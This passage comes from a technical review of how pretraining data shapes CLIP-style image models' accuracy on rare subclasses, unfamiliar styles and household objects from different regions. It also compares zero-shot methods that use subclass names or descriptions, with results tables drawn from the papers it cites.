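| Ordinary fine-tuning | 71.1% | 47.0% |
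| LP-FT | 72.0% | 47.7% |
| CLIPood | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| Fine-tuning with the test domain included | 91.0% | 75.8% |

Ordinary fine-tuning did worse than zero-shot CLIP on both kinds of picture, and LP-FT, which had worked well on BREEDS, was only slightly better. Even CLIPood lost 28 points on low-alignment pictures. Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly exploit what CLIP already learned and add few features that generalize to new domains.

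Their names for the two groups, "in-pretraining" and "out-of-pretraining", could be misleading, because a picture can have a low alignment score even if its content was in the pretraining data. It may be a cluttered scene in which the labelled object is small, and the researchers found that object size was correlated with the score on all but one of the datasets. Low-scoring pictures are also harder in general, since the model trained on the test domain lost 15 points on them too.

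TerraIncognita, another set of wildlife photos from automatic cameras, has a large effect on the averages. On its low-alignment pictures, CLIPood scored 19.9%, compared with 83.2% for the model that had trained on the test location. Without this dataset, CLIPood's average disadvantage shrinks from 19 points to about 8 on low-alignment pictures, and from 6 points to less than 1 on high-alignment pictures (calculated from the scores for each dataset). So for objects like those in the other four datasets, good pretraining nearly removed the need for examples from the test domain when CLIP already connected the picture with its label.

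Engineers can use the alignment score without access to the pretraining data. For example, they could use a few dozen labelled images of dalmatians to check how strongly CLIP associates them with "dog" before deciding whether to fine-tune. A low score could be a useful warning, though it doesn't show why the association is weak.

### When partial coverage makes things worse

The pretraining data can also include only some classes in a given style. In experiments on this, Kempf and colleagues trained models on several datasets of similar size and tested them all on sketches of the same held-out classes. The first and last rows mark the ends of the range, from training almost entirely on photographs to training on sketches of the test classes as well.

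| Pretraining data | Accuracy on held-out sketches |
|---|---|
| Almost only photographs | 19.5% |
| Photographs and sketches of some other classes | 19.2% |
| Photographs and several styles, but no sketches | 30.1% |
| The same styles, and sketches of some other classes | 28.1% |
| The same styles, and sketches of classes that are not possible answers | 36.9% |
| The same styles, and sketches that include the test classes | 44.3% |

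Adding other styles, such as paintings and clip art, raised accuracy by about 10 points even without any sketches. When Kempf and colleagues added styles one at a time, some helped a lot, while others had little effect or slightly lowered accuracy.

Adding sketches of only some classes made the model slightly worse at recognising sketches of the rest. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model was learning to assume that every sketch shows one of the classes it has seen as sketches. Those classes were among the possible answers in the test, so this shortcut would lead to wrong choices. When they replaced these sketches with sketches of classes that were not possible answers, accuracy rose from 28.1% to 36.9%. This fits their explanation, although the new sketches came from a different collection and may have differed in other ways.

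A similar shortcut could affect subclasses. If spotted coats appeared only on cats in the pretraining data, a dalmatian's spots might make the model less likely to label it a dog. Adding more spotted cats would increase the variety of animals in the data but might make dalmatians harder to recognise.

The most extreme failure was on very simple doodles. A model trained on several styles and on doodles of some classes classified 50.7% of new doodles of those classes correctly, but only 1.7% of doodles of the other classes. Half of the training captions named the style, which might have encouraged the model to treat doodles separately. Removing the style from the captions brought the final features of doodles closer to those of other pictures, but accuracy on doodles of the other classes was still only 0.7%.

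Kempf and colleagues then found that, in the model's intermediate layers, doodles shared fewer features and important neurons with other pictures of the same class than those pictures shared with each other. A model that processes doodles separately can learn the classes that appear as doodles in its training data, but it can't easily use what it learned from photographs to recognise doodles of other classes. This explanation is plausible, but the difference in one measure of similarity was modest (0.218 against 0.268), and the analysis does not show that separate processing caused the failure.

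The results on diversity may differ because diversity helps only when it matches the kind of shift. More styles helped with a new style, but more subclasses did not help with new cameras. If so, more subclasses might help with a new subclass. The closest evidence is the gain on Living-17 from unlabelled pictures of related subclasses, but that experiment added both pictures and subclasses, so either could explain the gain. A clean test would vary the number of subclasses in pretraining, as Ramanujan and colleagues did, and measure accuracy on subclasses missing from both the pretraining data and the task's labels.

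## Rare subclasses and the amount of data they need

A web collection can include dalmatians but have too few pictures of them for a model to learn the breed well. Large pretraining sets probably have many more subclasses with too few pictures than subclasses with none. The important question for these rare subclasses is how accuracy grows with the number of pictures.

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often thousands of concepts occur in pretraining data and compared those counts with models' accuracy. They found that average accuracy rose by about the same amount each time the number of pictures of a concept grew tenfold, with no threshold at which models start to recognise a concept.

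### Counting concepts in captions and pictures

Udandarao and colleagues collected 4,029 concepts from 27 test datasets. Most are class names, such as "goldfish", or nouns from captions. They then counted each concept in three steps:

1. Software reduces the words in every caption to their dictionary forms and builds an index of which captions contain which words. For a name of several words, it keeps the captions that contain all of them.
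2. An image-tagging model called RAM++ checks every picture for each concept on the list.
3. The final count includes only the pairs in which both the caption and the picture match.

The third step is there because captions often leave out what a picture shows. A photo of a dalmatian captioned "Sunday in the park" does little to teach CLIP the word "dalmatian". The picture and its caption shared none of the listed concepts in 5% to 36% of pairs, depending on the dataset.

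The counts cover five pretraining sets, the largest with 400 million pairs. Udandarao and colleagues compared them with the zero-shot accuracy of 10 CLIP models, and also with the output of 24 image generators. For every CLIP architecture and pretraining set they tried, accuracy roughly followed a log-linear trend,

$$\text{accuracy}(n)\approx a+b\log_{10}n,$$

where $n$ is the number of matching pairs and $b$ is the gain in accuracy from ten times as many. The word "exponential" in the title refers to the cost of following this line. Equal steps in accuracy need 10, 100 and then 1,000 times the data.

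Each point on their plots is an average over many concepts of similar frequency, so the line describes a typical concept. A particular concept with 1,000 pictures could be much easier or harder to recognise than the line suggests.

Models might also do better on frequent concepts for other reasons, such as near-copies of the test pictures in the training data. To check this, Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million pairs most similar to the test sets from a set of 200 million and tested models trained on the rest. Accuracy fell substantially, but the log-linear trend remained. Rare concepts might also be harder to tell apart. There is some evidence against this, since accuracy still followed frequency in models trained on 30 million computer-generated pictures and captions, where the concepts had quite different frequencies from those on the web. Difficulty could still play a role,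 because nobody took one concept and varied only its frequency.

These tests required CLIP to identify each specific concept, whereas a classifier with a subclass gap only has to predict the superclass. A model trained on too few images of dalmatians to distinguish them from Great Danes may still label a dalmatian "dog". The trend therefore probably overstates how much rarity lowers accuracy when the label is broad.

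### Ten times the data and the same gap

The log-linear trend makes it hard to close an accuracy gap by scaling up, because each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying the number of images by the same factor. Suppose, for illustration, that each tenfold rise in frequency adds 10 points of accuracy, that a subclass with 100 images has 40% accuracy, and that no subclass can exceed 95%. That subclass would need about 32 million images to reach the ceiling.

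| Change to the data | Images, rare subclass | Images, common subclass | Accuracy, rare | Accuracy, common | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100 | 100,000 | 40% | 70% | 30 |
| everything × 10 | 1,000 | 1 million | 50% | 80% | 30 |
| everything × 100 | 10,000 | 10 million | 60% | 90% | 30 |
| everything × 1,000 | 100,000 | 100 million | 70% | 95% | 25 |
| everything × 10,000 | 1 million | 1 billion | 80% | 95% | 15 |
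| rare subclass only × 10 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 50% | 70% | 20 |
| rare subclass only × 1,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 70% | 70% | 0 |

Multiplying all the data by ten raises accuracy on both the rare and the common subclass by 10 points, so the gap stays at 30 points. The gap narrows only when accuracy on the common subclass nears its ceiling. Until then, the ratio of the rare subclass's error rate to the common subclass's rises. Two tenfold increases in data, for example, take it from 2 (60% against 30%) to 4 (40% against 10%).

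Collecting the rare subclass narrows the gap at once, and for far less work. If the whole dataset has 400 million pictures, multiplying it by ten means finding another 3.6 billion. Finding 900 more pictures of the rare subclass raises its accuracy by the same 10 points. (The illustration assumes that pictures of one subclass teach the model nothing about another. In practice related subclasses help, so more data of every kind could do somewhat better than the table.)

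Adding a second web crawl would resemble the rows in which everything grows together, because concepts that are rare in one pretraining set tend to be rare in others. Udandarao and colleagues found that concept frequencies were strongly correlated across pretraining sets, with coefficients between 0.63 and 0.97, although the sets differed greatly in size and filtering method. Every set had a long-tailed distribution, with more than two-thirds of the concepts extremely rare relative to the size of the dataset.

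### The test set of rare concepts

Udandarao and colleagues built a benchmark called "Let It Wag!" to test rare concepts directly. It covers the 290 concepts that were least frequent across the pretraining sets, including eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. The researchers downloaded 130,000 test images, divided evenly among the concepts, and checked the labels by hand.

All 40 CLIP models evaluated on a test of rare concepts did worse on it than on ImageNet, by up to 20 points. Models trained on OpenAI's and Google's private data also did worse, so the same concepts are probably rare in that data too. Some of the drop may come from the difficulty of telling similar classes apart. A wormsnake has many lookalikes, and a test with several similar birds or snakes is hard even for a model trained on plenty of data.

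Among the larger models, each extra point on ImageNet came with about 1.58 extra points on "Let It Wag!". At that rate, a model that improves from 70% to 80% on ImageNet gains almost 16 points on the rare concepts, and the gap between the two scores narrows by nearly 6. This would be expected if accuracy on common concepts were already approaching its ceiling. Bigger models may also learn more from the few pictures they have of rare concepts, although the models differed in their training data as well as their size.

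### Why CLIP copes with imbalance better than ordinary classifiers

*What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* reports that CLIP is less affected by imbalance than a supervised classifier, which learns from labels alone, although the log-linear trend would seem to suggest that CLIP is badly affected. The rank correlation between how often an ImageNet class occurs in the training data and how accurately the model recognises it was weaker for CLIP, and it weakened further as the pretraining data grew. CLIP was also much less likely to predict a common class when it was uncertain.

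These findings conflict less than they seem to. A clear trend in averages can still predict individual classes poorly. Some ImageNet classes are also hard for reasons unrelated to frequency. For instance, ImageNet has separate classes for "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and no amount of data would teach a model to tell them apart reliably. A model can also do better than a classifier trained on labels and still do badly on rare concepts.

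The controlled experiments in the study point to several causes:

- CLIP compares each picture only with the captions in its batch. In a batch of 1,024 captioned ImageNet pictures, only about 600 of the 1,000 classes appear. When the correct class is rare, many of the common ones are therefore absent and can't pull the answer towards themselves. An ordinary classifier has to choose among all 1,000 classes every time. When the experimenters gave it a random subset of classes at each step instead, its bias towards common classes fell to about the level of a CLIP model trained on captions that contained only class names. Subsets of around 100 classes worked well.
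- More descriptive captions also helped. Adding titles, descriptions and tags made CLIP more accurate and weakened the link between accuracy and frequency.
- With more training pictures, overall accuracy and robustness to imbalance improved together. Greater variety within each class had a similar effect on robustness.
- Pictures of things outside the 1,000 classes helped CLIP, which can learn from any caption. An ordinary classifier has no label for such pictures and gains nothing from them.

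When the experimenters held the number of pictures constant, web data made models more biased because it was extremely imbalanced.

These advantages have a limit. In the most severe test, which used fewer than half a million pictures and cut some classes to one picture or none, CLIP trained from scratch also failed on those classes. It did much better with a fixed text encoder from a CLIP model already trained at full scale. An ordinary classifier did about as well when it used that encoder's vectors for the class names and chose among random subsets of classes during training. The knowledge about the missing classes came from the encoder's earlier training, whose data included them.

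Models trained on 12 or 15 million pairs could hardly separate their worst classes from any others, while models trained on 400 million or more confused theirs mainly with a few near neighbours. This is encouraging for broad labels, because confusing two subclasses of the same superclass leaves the broad label correct. If CLIP mistakes a barn spider for a garden spider, the label "spider" is still correct. Confusion between superclasses would remain a problem, as with rare dogs that look like wolves.

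### The same objects in different homes

Everyday objects have rare subclasses, just as animals do. The label "stove", for example, covers both fitted electric cookers and clay hearths, and pictures on the English-language web probably show far more electric cookers. Two datasets let researchers measure this kind of gap. Dollar Street has about 38,000 pictures of household objects from homes with different incomes across the world. GeoDE has about 62,000 pictures of 40 kinds of object, which people in six regions took specifically for the dataset.

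These are real subpopulations, but not strictly absent subclasses, since the web probably has some pictures from every region. Poorer lighting or smaller objects in the frame could also explain part of a gap between regions, but earlier researchers found that picture quality in both datasets was consistent across regions.

*Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2023) tested 98 models on Dollar Street and GeoDE. It measured the difference in accuracy between images from Europe, where models generally did best, and Africa, where they did worst. The average ResNet had a gap of 14.5 points on Dollar Street and 5.0 on GeoDE. The best CLIP model had gaps of 17.0 and 6.5 points.

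On Dollar Street, models with higher ImageNet accuracy had a wider gap between regions. Models improved on both regions, but nearly twice as fast on Europe, and the gap more than tripled between the weakest models and the strongest. The tripling is less serious than it sounds, because the weakest models did poorly on both regions, which left little room for a gap. The difference in the rates of improvement is harder to explain this way. On GeoDE, models improved at much more similar rates on the two regions, and ImageNet accuracy did not predict the gap.

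Average accuracy on Dollar Street also rose slowly. Each extra percentage point on ImageNet came with about half a point on Dollar Street, compared with about 1.4 points on drawings, renditions and ObjectNet's odd poses. So a model can look increasingly robust on the usual shifted test sets while improving much less on ordinary objects in unfamiliar homes.

Neither more pretraining data nor larger models reduced the gap in this comparison, but the error bars were too wide to show whether scale made it worse. Richards and colleagues had more success retraining only the last layer of an ImageNet-trained transformer, using labelled pictures from Dollar Street's own training split. The Dollar Street gap fell from 17.1 points to 5.5, while average accuracy rose from 23% to 77%. Much of the accuracy gain may come from the model learning how Dollar Street uses its labels, since 23% is suspiciously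 low. The gap on GeoDE also fell, from 4.9 points to 1.6, and this result is more informative because the retraining used none of GeoDE's pictures. As with the BREEDS networks of 2020, some of the problem evidently lay in the final layer rather than the features.

### What English-only filtering removes

Engineers often keep only the pairs with English captions, either deliberately or by using a filter that favours English. In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) tested the effect by training Google's SigLIP models with equal compute on English pairs only, on pairs from the whole web in their original languages, and on the same worldwide pairs with the captions translated into English. The translated version separates the effect of the pictures from the difficulty of learning many languages. The table compares it with English-only training, and each accuracy is the average of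 three training runs.

| Zero-shot test | English only | Worldwide, translated |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 70.4% | 68.2% |
| Dollar Street | 48.5% | 50.0% |
| GeoDE | 91.8% | 92.8% |
| Landmarks around the world | 43.8% | 49.5% |

The English-only model tended to mistake foreign landmarks for similar ones in English-speaking countries, such as labelling the Milad Tower in Tehran as Toronto's CN Tower. On household objects, training on translated worldwide data raised accuracy by only 1.4 points overall, but by more for poor households. The English-only model got 29.9% right in the poorest homes and 62.4% in the richest, a gap of 32.5 points. Training on the translated data reduced that gap to 27.4 points.

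An engineer who chose between the datasets by ImageNet accuracy would pick English-only data, which gives worse results on all three of the other tests. But using both datasets reduces the tradeoff shown in the table. When Pouget and colleagues trained first on worldwide data and finished on English data, one of the models matched the English-only model on ImageNet and scored 45.9% on landmarks, about 2 points higher. Mixing the data from the start, with extra weight on English, raised the landmark score to 46.4% with almost the same ImageNet accuracy. Models that began with English data and finished on worldwide data lost about 2 points on ImageNet, much like models trained on worldwide data throughout.

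### A hundred times as many pictures

Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, ran an experiment similar to the illustration above. They gathered 100 billion captioned pictures at Google, without filtering for quality or language, and drew random samples of 1 billion and 10 billion from them. Random sampling keeps the proportions the same, so each larger dataset has about ten times as many pictures of every subclass as the one before it.

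Every model trained on 100 billion examples in total, so the model with the smallest dataset went through the same billion pictures 100 times. A rare object came up about equally often in each run, but the larger datasets had more distinct pictures of it. The experiment therefore measures the value of new pictures with the amount of training held constant.

These results are for the largest model. Each accuracy is 100% minus the reported error rate, and the last row is the difference in accuracy between income groups on Dollar Street's objects.

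| Test | 1 billion | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 70.4% | 74.4% | 75.1% |
| Dollar Street, naming objects | 50.0% | 51.4% | 52.6% |
| GeoDE, naming objects | 94.0% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Landmarks around the world | 51.9% | 59.9% | 61.2% |
| Dollar Street, guessing where a picture comes from | 35.4% | 40.9% | 46.3% |
| Income gap, in points | 32.2 | 33.0 | 32.1 |

Going from 10 to 100 billion pretraining examples made no significant difference overall on the usual Western-centred benchmarks, but it significantly improved results on tests of cultural diversity. Most of that gain came from identifying where a picture was taken, given ten labelled examples per place. Object naming improved by little more than a point at most. Features that help a model tell where in the world a kitchen is don't by themselves help it identify the stove.

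On Dollar Street, training on a hundred times as many images reduced the income gap only for the smallest of the three models, from 32.5 points to 29.0. The medium-sized model's gap rose from 29.7 to 30.4. The paper's conclusion that scale reduces such disparities is therefore broader than these results support. On GeoDE, the gap between regions fell by about a point each for the small and medium-sized models between 10 and 100 billion images, after rising by nearly as much between 1 and 10 billion. These results are roughly what the log-linear trend predicts when the number of images in every subclass grows in proportion. Pouget and colleagues reduced the income gap by 5 points by changing the mixture of data, without any increase in training.

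On a test that matches pictures to captions in 36 languages, seven languages with few web pages, including Telugu and Swahili, improved more than the others as the pretraining data grew from 10 billion to 100 billion examples. The difference was greater for larger models. Wang and colleagues found only a weak relationship between a language's starting accuracy and its improvement, which suggests that the common languages did not improve less simply because they had less left to gain.

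The seven languages together made up 0.8% of the data, and Maori alone only 0.001%. When Wang and colleagues raised each one to 1%, retrieval improved considerably in those languages and got slightly worse in the others. This method repeats existing pairs, so a model sees each Maori pair about a thousand times as often but still can't learn about objects that no Maori caption mentions. When they instead filtered the data with CLIP, keeping the 5 billion English pairs whose captions matched their images best, the model got better on Western-centred tests and worse on culturally diverse ones.

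The extra pictures did not clearly help a multimodal model that used the encoder. Wang and colleagues put their medium-sized encoders into PaliGemma, a Google model that answers questions about pictures in text, and fine-tuned it on a range of tasks. Its average score was 73.6 with the encoder trained on 1 billion pictures, 72.7 with 10 billion and 73.9 with 100 billion, but those tasks were not tests of rare objects. *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* suggests that rare data may hurt the performance of models that generate text more than it hurts CLIP's, because earlier studies found that such models' performance closely followed how often a fact appeared in training. The paper is from 2024, and none of these experiments tested its suggestion on the far larger multimodal models of 2026.

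### Collecting rare kinds on purpose

Collecting more pictures of rare subclasses requires a list of what to search for. One source is a knowledge graph, a database of things and the relations between them, such as "a tiger is a species of big cat". In *Using Knowledge Graphs to harvest datasets for efficient CLIP model training*, Ging, Walter and colleagues (2025) took 135,000 kinds of thing from Wikidata and WordNet, nearly half of them living organisms. They combined the better-known ones with attributes that language models suggested, such as "wolf in the snow", and used the results as queries in image search engines. The resulting collection, EntityNet, has 33 million pictures and cost about $10,000 in search fees.

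The table compares CLIP models on two species-identification tests, iNaturalist (10,000 species of all kinds) and CUB (200 bird species). The last column averages results on five shifted versions of ImageNet. The first three models share the ViT-B/16 architecture, and the fourth is much larger.

| Pretraining data | Pictures | iNaturalist | CUB | ImageNet | Shifted sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
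| OpenAI's CLIP data | 400 million | 9.2% | 56.1% | 68.3% | 58.6% |
| DataComp-1B | 1.4 billion | 15.3% | 79.0% | 73.5% | 64.4% |
| EntityNet | 33 million | 32.0% | 85.3% | 66.2% | 47.4% |
| DFN-5B, larger model | 5 billion | 25.1% | 88.1% | 83.4% | 76.3% |

On iNaturalist, a model trained on EntityNet beat one trained with far more compute on a dataset about 150 times the size. It was much weaker on test sets with a distribution shift, partly because the searches used to build EntityNet were for photographs and returned few drawings, the kind of gap that selective collection usually leaves.

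Fine-tuning on such a collection can also improve existing models. When Ging and colleagues fine-tuned the DataComp model on EntityNet, its iNaturalist accuracy rose from 15.3% to 34.9%. ImageNet accuracy stayed at 73.5%, and accuracy on the shifted sets fell by 3.4 points. Fine-tuning on only the living organisms raised iNaturalist accuracy further, to 42.7%, but cut ImageNet accuracy to 51.4%. That trade-off might be worthwhile for a wildlife specialist, but it would not be for most other users.

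Ging and colleagues also trained a smaller model, ViT-B/32, on random fractions of EntityNet. Since the fractions keep all proportions the same, the results provide a small-scale check on the log-linear trend.

| Pictures | iNaturalist | CUB | Rare Species |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 million | 2.8% | 27.4% | 11.8% |
| 4.1 million | 7.3% | 47.8% | 19.4% |
| 8.2 million | 13.2% | 64.9% | 28.0% |
| 16.4 million | 20.1% | 74.1% | 36.6% |
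| 32.7 million | 26.1% | 79.5% | 42.7% |

On iNaturalist each doubling added between 4.5 and 7 points, which is close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale. On CUB the gains shrank from 20 points to 5 as accuracy approached 80%, so the better-known birds were already levelling off. (Models with fewer pictures also trained for fewer steps, so the table combines the effects of data and compute.)

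The last column shows accuracy on the 400 species in the Rare Species benchmark, which Ging and colleagues deliberately excluded from the data by removing every entity and search query that named one of them. The smaller model still identified the right species 42.7% of the time, compared with 0.25% for guessing. Its accuracy was 6.9% when trained without any pictures of living organisms, and 42.0% when trained only on those pictures, which make up less than a third of the dataset. Nearly all of this accuracy therefore came from pictures of other species, and the total amount of data had very little effect.

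This evidence is closer to the hardest case, a dalmatian missing from both the pretraining data and the labels, than most of the evidence on CLIP. Some of the 400 species may still have entered the pretraining data through searches such as "bird in its nest". The names may also have helped. The benchmark allows the full Latin classification, so a model that has learned what a genus looks like can use the genus in an unfamiliar name. A classifier that only has to answer "bird" needs to learn less, because it doesn't have to tell species apart.

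## Atypical subclasses and the single class name

A model can recognise a subclass and still get its broad label wrong. *Embracing Diversity* (Moayeri, Rabbat et al., 2024) found that standard zero-shot classification labelled only 46% of king penguin pictures "bird", although it labelled 96% of birds correctly overall. The model had learned about penguins in pretraining, and their pictures lay close to the text "penguin" in its feature space. But they lay further from "bird", the only class name it was given for them.

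Low accuracy on one atypical subclass has little effect on the class average. With 20 equally common subclasses, as in Entity-13, one subclass at 46% lowers the average by less than 3 points. Atypical pictures can also show the same kind of thing in a different form. CLIP recognised 97.3% of typical pears, but only 45.2% of peeled pears and 30.3% of puréed ones.

This gap arises because the class name fits some subclasses better than others. The gap in the BREEDS experiments comes instead from subclasses missing from the labelled pictures, which zero-shot classification doesn't use.

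### Foxes and wolves on a circle

Zero-shot CLIP turns each class name into one vector and gives a picture the label whose vector is nearest to the picture's. To see how this can go wrong, suppose that all the vectors lie on a circle, with the text vectors for "fox" at 0° and "wolf" at 60°. The similarity of two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, so the boundary between the labels is at 30°.

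Moayeri and colleagues point out that an Arctic fox looks more like a typical wolf than a typical fox, and that the reverse holds for a red wolf. So put pictures of Arctic foxes at 40° and red wolves at 20°, with the texts "Arctic fox" and "red wolf" at the same angles. (The angles are made up.)

| Picture | "fox" | "wolf" | "Arctic fox" | "red wolf" | Label from two names | Label from four names |
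|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical fox, 0° | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.94 | fox | fox |
| Red wolf, 20° | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 1.00 | fox | wolf |
| Arctic fox, 40° | 0.77 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.94 | wolf | fox |
| Typical wolf, 60° | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.77 | wolf | wolf |

With two names, both atypical animals get the wrong label. With four names, each picture is nearest to its own subclass, so mapping that subclass back to "fox" or "wolf" gives the right label. But the extra names help only if they stay separate. If we average the vectors within each class, the fox average points to 20° and the wolf average to 40°. The boundary is then still at 30°, so the Arctic fox is again labeled a wolf.

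Real feature vectors have hundreds of dimensions, which leaves more room for a single vector to work. If class $i$ has the vector $c_i$, a picture $x$ from that class gets the right label when

$$x\cdot(c_i-c_j)>0\quad\text{for every other class } j.$$

The class vector therefore needs features that all members of the class share and no competing class has. Ordinary supervised training adjusts both the features and the class vectors towards this condition. But CLIP's text encoder computes the vector for "fox" without information about the competing labels. Contrastive training may even push the features of two fox images apart if their captions differ.

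### Does variety lower accuracy?

Moayeri and colleagues measured the variety within each ImageNet class as the average squared distance between its pictures' features and their mean. They used features from three networks: CLIP, DINO (trained without labels), and a network trained with labels. They then correlated the variety measured with each network's features with the accuracy of each of the three networks. All nine correlations were negative, from −0.28 to −0.72, so more varied classes tended to have lower accuracy.

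But this is only weak evidence against class names. The correlation was −0.28 when CLIP supplied both the features and the predictions, but −0.65 for the network trained with labels, which learned its class vectors from pictures. Varied classes seem to be harder for any classifier with one vector per class, and some may contain more cluttered or mislabelled pictures.

Moayeri and colleagues ran a more direct test that changed only the text. They ranked pictures by similarity to the class name, then to the class name plus an attribute that correctly described the subgroup. The longer text separated the subgroup from other classes better in the vast majority of cases, and the largest gains tended to be for atypical subgroups. Adding "molten" to "cake" raised average precision by more than 40 points. Average precision measures how well a score ranks the right pictures above the wrong ones.

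### Broad names and larger models

Models like CLIP generally handle broad class names poorly. In *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Recognition with Vision-Language Models*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) added 820 broader classes to ImageNet's 1,000, so that a picture of a leopard also counted as "feline" and "animal". They scored each broad class both by its own name and by the best match among the names of its narrowest subclasses. The table gives mean average precision, out of 100.

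| Model | Pretraining data | Broad class, own name | Broad class, narrow names | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 400 million pairs | 33.6 | 72.3 | 38.6 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 400 million pairs | 20.1 | 54.5 | 34.4 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 2 billion pairs | 25.0 | 62.7 | 37.7 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 2 billion pairs | 32.7 | 74.9 | 42.2 |
| UniCL | ImageNet-21K labels | 38.2 | 41.2 | 3.1 |

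Narrow names helped for 775 of the 820 broad classes. More data and larger models improved both scores but widened the difference between them. The small difference for UniCL, whose training labels include many broad classes, suggests that the wording of captions is a cause. People write "leopard" under a photo of a leopard, not "feline". Xu and colleagues found that moderately specific names appear more often than broad ones in LAION-2B captions. However, UniCL was also much worse at the narrow classes, which limits how much narrow names could help it.

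Some of the 820 classes are abstractions such as "signal", so these numbers probably overstate the problem for an everyday word like "dog". But labels in the BREEDS tasks can be quite abstract too. In *Visually Consistent Hierarchical Image Classification*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had CLIP predict both the superclass and the subclass of pictures in Entity-13. It got both right for only about half of them, and it often chose the right subclass but the wrong superclass.

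### Classifying among subclass names

The obvious remedy is to let the model choose among subclass names and then translate its answer. Novack, McAuley and colleagues (2023), in *CHiLS*, do this in four steps:

1. List subclasses for each label, either from an existing hierarchy or by asking a language model.
2. Run zero-shot classification over all the subclass names together, which gives each subclass $s$ a probability $p_{sub}(s)$.
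3. Run it again over the original labels, and multiply each subclass's probability by that of its superclass $G(s)$.
4. Take the highest product and return the superclass it belongs to:

$$\hat y=G\Big(\arg\max_s\ p_{sub}(s)\,p_{sup}(G(s))\Big).$$

The results below are for a large CLIP model. The "true names" are the names of the subclasses in the dataset, and GPT-3 generated ten names per class without access to the dataset.

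| Task | Superclass name only | True subclass names | GPT-3's names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living-17 | 91.1% | 93.8% | 91.6% |
| Non-living-26 | 79.8% | 90.7% | 81.7% |
| Entity-13 | 77.5% | 92.6% | 78.1% |
| Entity-30 | 70.3% | 88.9% | 71.7% |

Using the true names raised accuracy on Entity-30 by 18.5 points without any training, so the encoder could already recognise most of the pictures it mislabelled. Living-17, whose labels are familiar words for animals, left little room for improvement.

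Using the true names makes the task easier because they identify which subclasses to expect. But the list doesn't need to be exact. When Novack and colleagues added every other ImageNet subclass under each label, accuracy on Entity-30 was still 86.7%. GPT-3's lists did much worse, perhaps because they missed many of the subclasses in the pictures. Averaged over all the datasets, they raised accuracy only from 73.3% to 74.5%, and without the third step they lowered it to 71.6%. Even a perfect rule for choosing between the superclass answer and the subclass answer would have reached only 78.7%. A current language model would probably write better lists than GPT-3 did, but they would still be guesses about what the pictures contain.

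### Keeping only the closest matches

Subclass names can't describe a puréed pear, because purée isn't a kind of pear. Moayeri and colleagues therefore collect many sorts of description:

1. A language model, Vicuna-13B, lists kinds of each class, states it can be in, visual features, objects that appear with it and likely backgrounds. General attributes such as size, age, region and income level are added to every class, and the list reaches hundreds of descriptions per class.
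2. CLIP's text encoder turns each description into a separate vector.
3. For each picture $x$ and class $c$, the method finds the $k$ most similar descriptions, $T_k(x,c)$, and averages only their similarities:

$$\text{score}_c(x)=\frac1k\sum_{v\in T_k(x,c)}\cos(x,v).$$

4. The class with the highest score is the answer. The main experiments use $k=16$.

With this method, an Arctic fox can score highly as a fox even if it resembles only a few of the fox descriptions. The method raised accuracy from 46% to 74% on king penguins, from 96% to 97.6% on birds as a whole, and from 50% to 72% on pipe organs under the label "keyboard instrument".

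These are hand-picked successes, and the average gains are much smaller. The next table compares four methods that use the same CLIP model. In the "random words" column, each class name is paired with random text instead of real descriptions. "Worst fifth" is average accuracy on the 20% of subgroups where the method does worst.

| Test | Class name only | Random words | CHiLS | Closest 16 descriptions |
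|---|---|---|---|---|
| BREEDS, overall | 78.2% | 78.5% | 79.4% | 79.5% |
| BREEDS, worst fifth | 35.9% | 35.2% | 38.4% | 38.6% |
| Objects in varied states, overall | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.6% | 67.9% |
| Objects in varied states, worst fifth | 21.7% | 22.1% | 22.5% | 23.6% |
| Dollar Street, overall | 51.5% | 51.4% | 51.7% | 52.7% |
| Dollar Street, worst fifth | 11.0% | 10.7% | 12.7% | 15.1% |
| GeoDE, overall | 90.2% | 91.6% | 91.0% | 91.8% |
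| GeoDE, worst fifth | 70.0% | 74.4% | 71.6% | 74.6% |

The worst subgroups gained 2 to 5 points and overall accuracy rose by 1 to 2 points, so these tests showed no trade-off between the two. On GeoDE, though, random words gave nearly the whole gain, so the content of the descriptions can't have mattered much there. On Dollar Street, random words did nothing, which makes its 4-point gain for the worst subgroups more convincing. Even so, 15.1% is a very low score. Most of the errors on the worst subgroups remain, and either the right descriptions are still missing or the names were never the main problem.

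Lowering the number of matches $k$ from a full average at first improved accuracy both overall and on the worst classes. Below a certain point, accuracy on the worst classes kept improving but overall accuracy fell, because a single misleading description could then decide the answer.

Some newer methods use language models to write descriptions of each class but then average them into a single vector. *Making Better Mistakes in CLIP-Based Zero-Shot Classification with Hierarchy-Aware Language Prompts* (2025) does this with descriptions that take the label hierarchy into account, and *Beyond Templates* (2026) does something similar for satellite images. This can improve a class's vector, but as the example of foxes and wolves shows, it can also leave the boundary unchanged.

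### Where extra names fail

Someone, or some language model, has to think of the right name, and an engineer who doesn't know that a new machine part exists can't add it to the list. For varied classes, *To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction* (2025) suggests clustering example pictures and storing one vector per cluster, which requires pictures of the subclass but not its name.

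A class name also doesn't help if the text encoder never learned what it refers to. *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (2026) reports that zero-shot CLIP reached only 3% accuracy on iNaturalist with scientific names as labels. Choosing descriptive words from a few pictures of each class raised accuracy to 7.25%, which is still too low to be of much use.

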